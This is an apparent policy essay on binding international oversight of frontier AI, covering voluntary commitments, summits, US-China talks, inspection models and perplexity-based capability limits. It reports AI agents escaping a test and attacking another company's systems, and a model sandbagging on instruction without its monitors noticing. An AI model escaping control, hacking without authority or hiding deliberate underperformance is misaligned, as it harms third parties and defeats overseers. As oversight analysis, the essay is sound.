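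Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised to assign responsibility for safety internally and give the work enough resources. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

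These promises apply to models in training as well as released ones, so they are broad enough to cover the July attack. The companies also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that they could not publish "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. A government could ask for OpenAI's assessment of its prototype, but the commitments would not oblige OpenAI to hand it over.

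The signatories' record is mixed. METR's 2025 comparison of safety policies covered twelve of the twenty. The other eight, including the three Chinese developers and France's Mistral AI, had no policy that METR counted. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its finished framework in August, six months late.

No company's published framework scored above 35% in the study by Stelling and colleagues. The study used a stricter standard than the commitments do, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But many frameworks left it unclear who could stop a release, which makes the promise to hold back a dangerous model hard to check.

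The commitments name nobody to decide whether a company has broken them, so the first public accusation of a breach went unresolved. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety testing until weeks later. That August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had checked the model.

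A more serious question is whether Anthropic's 2026 policy is consistent with the promise it signed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. The policy allows Anthropic to report that the industry as a whole is running an unacceptable risk and still carry on. Anthropic could argue that its own share of the risk is within its thresholds, but the policy is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the promise, which made no exception for a risk that rivals were also running.

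Legislators have since made parts of the Seoul promises binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give theirs to the AI Office. Mistral AI signed that code, so it must now submit a framework, which it had not published by the time of METR's comparison. The commitments probably made these laws easier to pass, because companies could hardly object to writing frameworks they had already promised.

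### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 governments took a similar approach with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which they adopted on 30 October 2023. In it, they ask developers to test their models before and after release, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. The code is voluntary, and the G7 expected governments to add their own rules.

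In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a common questionnaire on matters such as how they evaluate risks, who is responsible for those risks and how they handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and expects companies to update them every year. Thirteen companies initially pledged to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta or xAI.

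Asking every company the same questions makes it easier to notice when one gives a specific answer and another a vague one. But the companies write their own answers, and the framework has no auditor to check them against internal records. A developer could truthfully report that it monitors its agents and omit that it does not run the monitors on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was not running its monitors on such tests before the July attack. An outsider who suspected this kind of gap could not use the framework to demand the logs.

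The annual schedule also suits AI development poorly, since a company may release several models between reports. The framework is better for reporting stable matters, such as which committee reviews a risk assessment, than the condition of a particular model.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest voluntary text, a set of ten principles, is even less demanding. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, then organised confidential talks and published the ten principles on 4 December.

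LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that developers have pledged to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. The Dumfries House Principles also call for human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", according to the Ditchley Foundation's summary, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

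It is unclear which companies have agreed to the principles. LaCasse, relaying the BBC, described Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation named the same companies and Amazon, but said only that the contributors included participants from them. Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The foundation's wording is the safest guide, and it implies only that a company may have helped write the principles, not that it promised to follow them.

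The Ditchley Foundation wrote that the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system" and are meant to help people ask the right questions. The private setting may have encouraged rivals to speak frankly, and the King acknowledged that the talks involved robust debate and some disagreement. But because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot learn which companies resisted which ideas.

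Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, believes engineers must be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitor systems as they change and be able to intervene when something goes wrong. On 27 June OpenAI's responders were able to intervene and decided not to. A company could endorse all ten principles and still have no rule about who reviews such a decision.

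### Government institutes and their network

Governments have also created bodies to study AI together, which have expertise but no authority over companies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which matters because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently.

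In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. It also describes the work more accurately, since the members measure models and do not supervise the companies that build them.

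The network has no access to AI models beyond what its members already have. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it first, the institute could not use the network to insist on a test. The EU's AI Office can demand a model under EU law, but it has to protect companies' confidential information, so it could not share everything with the other members. Common methods would still help if the other members' governments later gained powers of their own, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a result that several institutes had reproduced.

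### Scientists and the United Nations

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collects the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed to each of the January 2025 and February 2026 editions. The report does not recommend particular policies, and its contributors do not inspect companies. They have no special access to worrying results that a developer keeps to itself.

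The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence about AI. Governments and others discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

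Many countries in the UN bodies have no frontier developer, but an escaped agent could attack their hospitals and ministries. These countries have few other places to raise the matter, and most have no AI law that would affect a company in San Francisco. Through the dialogue they can question the American government in public, which may be uncomfortable for it, but they can't require OpenAI to attend or answer.

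The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so the government with the most influence over the leading developers is unlikely to help the panel get information from them.

### The summits up to 2026

The series of summits that produced the Seoul commitments has since moved away from safety. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models, and China took part alongside the United States. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment and public benefit, and the American and British governments refused to sign its declaration.

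The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 had wider support, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. Companies made useful new pledges there to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but no government used the summit to establish who would check the older promises from Seoul. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

A summit can give companies a deadline, as the Paris summit did for their safety frameworks. Summits work less well for judging the companies, because each host chooses its own agenda and wants them to attend. Fewer chief executives might come if the host used the meeting to list the promises their companies had broken.

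### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments could do more than any summit to bind developers, since most frontier developers are based in one country or the other. After a meeting in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. No public text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

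Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The two sides' accounts of that meeting differ in how much they contain and in how firmly anyone can rely on them:

- China's official account included the statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". As Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*, he gave no details.
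- US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's statement may be accurate, because leaders sometimes agree on things they do not want to publish. But without a written text, neither government can hold the other to specific terms, and a later administration could deny that the agreement existed. Even a written agreement would restrict the two countries' armed forces and would not affect how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model.

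The incident channel is more relevant to safety teams, because each government would need information from its developers to use it. Governments might not get that information. If an agent from a Californian company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, SB 53 might not require the company to tell anyone. If the company did report it, California's Office of Emergency Services could pass the report to federal officials but would not have to, and those officials could then decide whether to tell China. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in which China took the intrusion for a deliberate American attack. But the developer would first have to notice that its agent had escaped, and a phone call within hours would matter more than a full report.

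### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain wants to bring both governments into a broader agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported the plan in September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The British government calls the proposed text the Manchester Compact. The G20 summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

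EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. These correspond to two of the four tests, disclosure and judgement, and most existing voluntary texts are weak on both. But Britain has not specified who would receive the reports, who would choose the checkers or what would happen to a company that failed. A country could satisfy a loosely worded compact by pointing to arrangements it already has, much as it could under the Council of Europe's convention.

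The G20 has no court or inspectors. Its leaders work by consensus and normally issue declarations that create no legal duties. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico story, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a way to avoid a veto. A smaller group could adopt stronger terms, but without the United States and China it would have no authority over most of the companies whose safety teams matter.

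IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported Burnham's warning that AI could outpace human oversight. His summit is almost a year away, and OpenAI's agents took about two months to go from their first message to an attack on another company. Before the summit, Britain could test part of the compact by asking the developers that took part in the Dumfries House talks to start reporting escapes to the AI Security Institute, including those that harm nobody. The companies could refuse, but other governments would then know before the Manchester meeting how far they could probably rely on a voluntary promise about incidents.

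## What would binding international oversight require?

Binding international oversight would require the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, to accept a common standard, let inspectors check compliance and face a penalty for refusing. Existing international bodies usually deal with private firms through governments, which have legal power over them. An oversight system for AI built the same way would need national regulators that can legally examine a safety team's work. The United States has no such regulator at the federal level.

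### Nuclear inspectors, aviation auditors and financial blacklists

Nuclear safeguards are the strictest of the three systems that people most often suggest as models for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by counting items, taking samples, and examining seals and cameras. A private company that runs a reactor in Japan has to admit them because Japan agreed to the inspections. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

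Relying on countries' declarations proved inadequate in 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared places in countries that accept it, often at 24 hours' notice. An AI inspectorate would need a similar right, since a company might not declare a model like the prototype behind most of the damage in July 2026.

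The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in two ways. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. The nuclear system is also strictest with countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections. The same arrangement for AI would mean inspecting countries like Brazil while largely exempting the AI companies in California. The United States and China could also veto any UN Security Council action against themselves.

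The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national regulators and leaves the oversight of airlines to them. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines fix faults. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other countries can act on its findings. In 2015 it announced a significant safety concern about Thailand, and the United States later downgraded its own rating of Thailand's regulator, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its airlines.

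International audits of aviation regulators are a useful model for AI because the auditors would not need to see any company's model weights. They could check whether California's Office of Emergency Services employs people who understand safety evaluations, and whether it questions what companies send. But AI regulators lack the detailed, shared standards that aviation regulators have built on decades of accident investigations. An airline also needs permission to land in another country, whereas an escaped AI agent can reach a foreign hospital's computers without permission.

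The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Experts from member governments review one another's laws and how well they work, and the task force publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then become more cautious about dealing with those countries. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

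The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine anyone, but its listing of countries has a large effect, and it produced its first recommendations within a year of its founding. However, listing works best against countries that depend on foreign banks. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, and the task force did not list it. An AI blacklist would probably have the same bias, and the most powerful AI companies are in the countries that would be hardest to list.

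### Certificates, inspectors, computing caps and red lines

Robert Trager and colleagues combined the aviation and financial models in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulators enforced common standards. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. If a country's regulator failed its audit, the country's developers would lose foreign customers and perhaps computing power, which would give them a commercial reason to want a stricter regulator at home.

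The penalty would be difficult to use against the United States, because other members would have to give up American AI and American companies design most of the advanced chips. The US government, however, already uses chips this way. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that a new rule, meant to keep China from using American-designed chips offshore, would require data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain US licences. Trade limits can thus control companies in other countries, but an international scheme would need the United States to impose them on its behalf.

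An inspection agency would deal with companies more directly. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and test whether companies met safety standards. Such an agency could find a weak safeguard that an audit of the national regulator would miss. But it would need far more experts than that audit would, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to find enough for its own work.

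Other proposals would cap the computing power used to train a model. Governments would register AI chips, monitor large data centres and prohibit training runs above the cap. Under the most restrictive versions, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence and ban research that made the cap easier to evade. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to slow development enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

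Chips are easier to count than models, and large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. A run a tenth that size needs only 10,000 chips for the same period, so a cap on training compute becomes harder to enforce as it is lowered.

A binding treaty would probably need a lower training-compute threshold than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 53 and South Korea's law. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than that in a single training run, and often far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art, so a treaty that copied the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold could miss some of the most capable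 models in the world. Both laws have the same problem, although SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

Red lines would ban specific dangerous behaviors and capabilities, however much computing power a model used. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed several, including bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and on AI that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December.

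A red line can apply to what a model does or to what it is able to do. In July, OpenAI's agents would have crossed a line against unauthorised hacking, but an inspector might have learned of it only after the damage. A line against the ability to hack well-defended systems could stop a model earlier. It might also have prohibited GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with safeguards after rating its hacking ability Critical. Governments that wanted such models for defence would resist this stricter line.

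### The limits OpenAI proposed

The companies have asked for shared rules too. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that the world needed common safety standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both companies had released new models in the week after first calling for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

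On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

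OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gives the *i*th correct token a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, its average loss over *N* tokens is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

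Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the model's average loss per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would forbid developers from training a model whose perplexity fell below an agreed number.

Pachocki's published figures show why OpenAI thinks the matter is urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from them, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that log-perplexity (*L*) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on its own private code, so other companies cannot compare their models on the same test. A neutral body would have to supply a shared test.

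Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to relying on it for a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward.

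Two OpenAI models support the first of these points. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would have treated the two models alike.

Companies could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project imagined a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite even if it could do almost everything else. An auditor would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, the auditor would have to read the company's training algorithms and data and try to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also warned that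 companies could keep inventing better training methods during a pause. A company that then broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly.

They still support a perplexity limit as part of a larger system, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post sets no first limit, names nobody to check the companies and attaches no penalty. A perplexity score would be more useful as one of several readings that could prompt an inspection than as the only limit. The agreement will not be binding if each company measures itself, even if the number is well chosen.

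### How would an inspector verify a delay?

On the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Outsiders cannot confirm that training was ever planned for November, or judge in January whether the security is good enough.

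Suppose an international inspector has to check a similar promise. A Californian company finishes a model on 1 March and promises not to release it, or let staff use it for ordinary work, until its safeguards block 99% of a fixed set of hacking requests. On 20 April it announces that the safeguards have passed. The inspector would need to establish six things:

| What the inspector must establish | Records and access needed | Legal power needed | Technically possible today? |
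|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose the test and pass mark in advance | A dated test plan | A duty to file the plan before testing | Yes |
| The company released the same system it tested | Digital fingerprints of the weights and safeguards | Access to both at the company's offices | Yes |
| The safeguards passed | All test results, including failures, and a chance to repeat the test | A right to test without the company watching | Mostly |
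| Staff did not use the model early | Access logs and records of what AI agents did | A duty to keep the logs and hand them over | Partly |
| No copy ran somewhere else | Lists of chips, cloud contracts and electricity use | Entry to data centres, including rented ones | Only in part |
| Managers did not hide objections | Safety advice, committee minutes and interviews | A right to question staff, with protection from retaliation | Yes |

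The fingerprint in the second row is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the inspector can check whether the model has changed by comparing the hashes from the test and launch day, without taking the model away. The hash must also cover the filters and instructions around the model, because otherwise the company could pass the test with strict filters and loosen them before release.

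The inspector can repeat the test, and government institutes already do similar work. The result is less certain if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to fail questions deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. The inspector should therefore also look at how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The hardest part is proving that something did not happen. Software can make deletions from a log detectable, but the log will still miss any copy of a model that never connected to it. Some recent AI chips can produce a signed record of the software they run, but inspectors have not shown that these records can be trusted when a determined company or government has physical control of the chips. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so satellite pictures and electricity bills are of limited help.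 Oversight would therefore have to rely partly on surprise visits and whistleblowers.

Binding international oversight would require a US law that admitted inspectors, punished false declarations and let a court order entry if a company refused. The inspectors would also need a right to report a failure to someone able to stop a model's release. No international inspector currently has any of these legal powers over an American developer. The European Commission can demand model weights and employee-level access under EU law, but no world inspectorate exists to receive the results.

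METR took about two months to review one of Anthropic's risk reports, which is longer than the seven-week delay in this example. If the company filed its test plan and hashes as it went along, the inspector could do most of the work before 20 April. Otherwise, the inspector would have to reconstruct the delay from whatever records the company had kept.

### Secrecy, rivalry and American opposition

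Governments have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from their most capable models. An inspector might be a spy, and a company that sells chatbots to the public may also do secret work for the military. Stolen model weights could leave every country less safe.

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections of private companies. From 1988, under a treaty banning medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a privately owned rocket plant in Utah, while Americans did the same at a Soviet factory. International inspectors still visit private American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but US law lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security and bars samples from leaving the country. Inspectors of AI companies could accept similar limits by working on company premises with equipment that both sides had checked. A broad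 security exemption would leave a serious gap, but even a partial inspection would give other countries more information than they have now.

American opposition is a more immediate obstacle. President Trump told the UN in September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and in Shenzhen on 19 November he promised to resist anything that would "stifle" it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed in Shenzhen. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard had him opposing any form of "robust regulation", which would include strict American laws, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted him as opposing "globalist regulation", which is aimed at international rules. Either version leaves little room for a treaty, which would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

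Even if the United States did not take part, other countries could agree on standards, train auditors and review one another's regulators, as countries have done for money laundering. Until the United States joined, the group would have little influence over American companies beyond what the EU already has through its market. But a working system would be in place if the United States decided to join later, perhaps after another serious incident.

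Rivalry with China partly explains this opposition. Trump has said that America is well ahead and will stay there, and it could lose that lead if China secretly broke an agreement. Xi called in Shenzhen for human control of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported, but that call requires very little of China. Admitting inspectors to DeepSeek would be a better test of its willingness to accept oversight.

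Distrust makes verification more necessary, and it did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing to inspections during the Cold War. But missiles were easier to count than copies of a model. Before trying to cap secret research, the United States and China should therefore start with an agreement on something each side can check, such as prompt notice when an AI agent escapes across a border.

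### Slow treaties, captured rules and too much power

Treaties can take years to agree and longer to take effect. The Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature for more than two years and has one ratification. A limit written into a treaty in 2026 might be useless by the time it took effect.

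The usual solution is to put the lasting duties in the treaty and let a technical body update the details. ICAO's council can adopt new aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member countries object. A country that cannot comply has to tell ICAO how its own practices differ. An AI body could revise its tests and thresholds the same way, but governments would have to trust it with decisions worth billions of dollars to their companies.

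That would make the body an attractive target for lobbying. Large developers have most of the experts and data, and they could favour rules that they already meet but smaller rivals cannot afford. They could also use vague international proposals to delay stricter national laws. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* that critics had called OpenAI's earlier policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Such critics could point out that the company's November proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty.

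OpenAI gave up something of value by publishing its loss figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Governments can use what companies know without letting them control the result if companies supply data and comment on drafts, officials without a financial stake choose the limits, and a separate body checks compliance. Applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models would protect smaller firms.

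An agency strong enough to resist the companies could itself become dangerous. Whoever controlled the world's AI chips could decide which countries and businesses received advanced AI, and a government could use the monitoring to watch its critics. Altman has warned against concentrating data and computing power in a few companies or governments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. In 2023 he and his co-authors thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

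This argument is strong against an agency that owns the chips or approves every use of AI, but weaker against inspectors who visit a few dozen large data centres, cannot run models for their own purposes, and must justify their orders before an independent court. Power is already concentrated in the companies that build the models, and most people affected by these companies' decisions have no say in them. Altman made a similar point when he told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

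### Would strong national regulators be enough?

A simpler answer is to give national regulators real power instead of creating an international body. A good regulator in the United States and another in China could cover most of the danger. They would have courts and police to enforce their decisions, speak the staff's language and be able to act the same day. A US inspector with the power to stop a test might have ended OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June without a treaty.

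For the most part, national regulation should come before international oversight, because all three international systems depend on national authorities. ICAO's method of auditing national regulators, for example, would achieve little in a country without one. A federal law requiring independent checks of how companies train AI models and use them internally would do more for safety in the next year than any treaty governments could realistically finish in that time.

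A national regulator has reasons to be lenient with a company its government regards as an asset. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, investigators criticised the US aviation regulator for delegating much of the safety certification to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. Other regulators could act because the aircraft landed at their airports and they had the authority to ground them. Foreign regulators would have no such control over an AI model being tested in California.

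National regulators also face the same competitive pressure as the companies. If each government fears that a strict rule will help its rival, both may choose weaker rules than they would agree to together. Foreign victims have little influence over either government. An international arrangement could start by addressing these two problems, auditing whether each regulator does its job and requiring it to warn other countries when a model escapes. Inspectors and shared limits on capability could follow once the two main governments had regulators able to enforce them.
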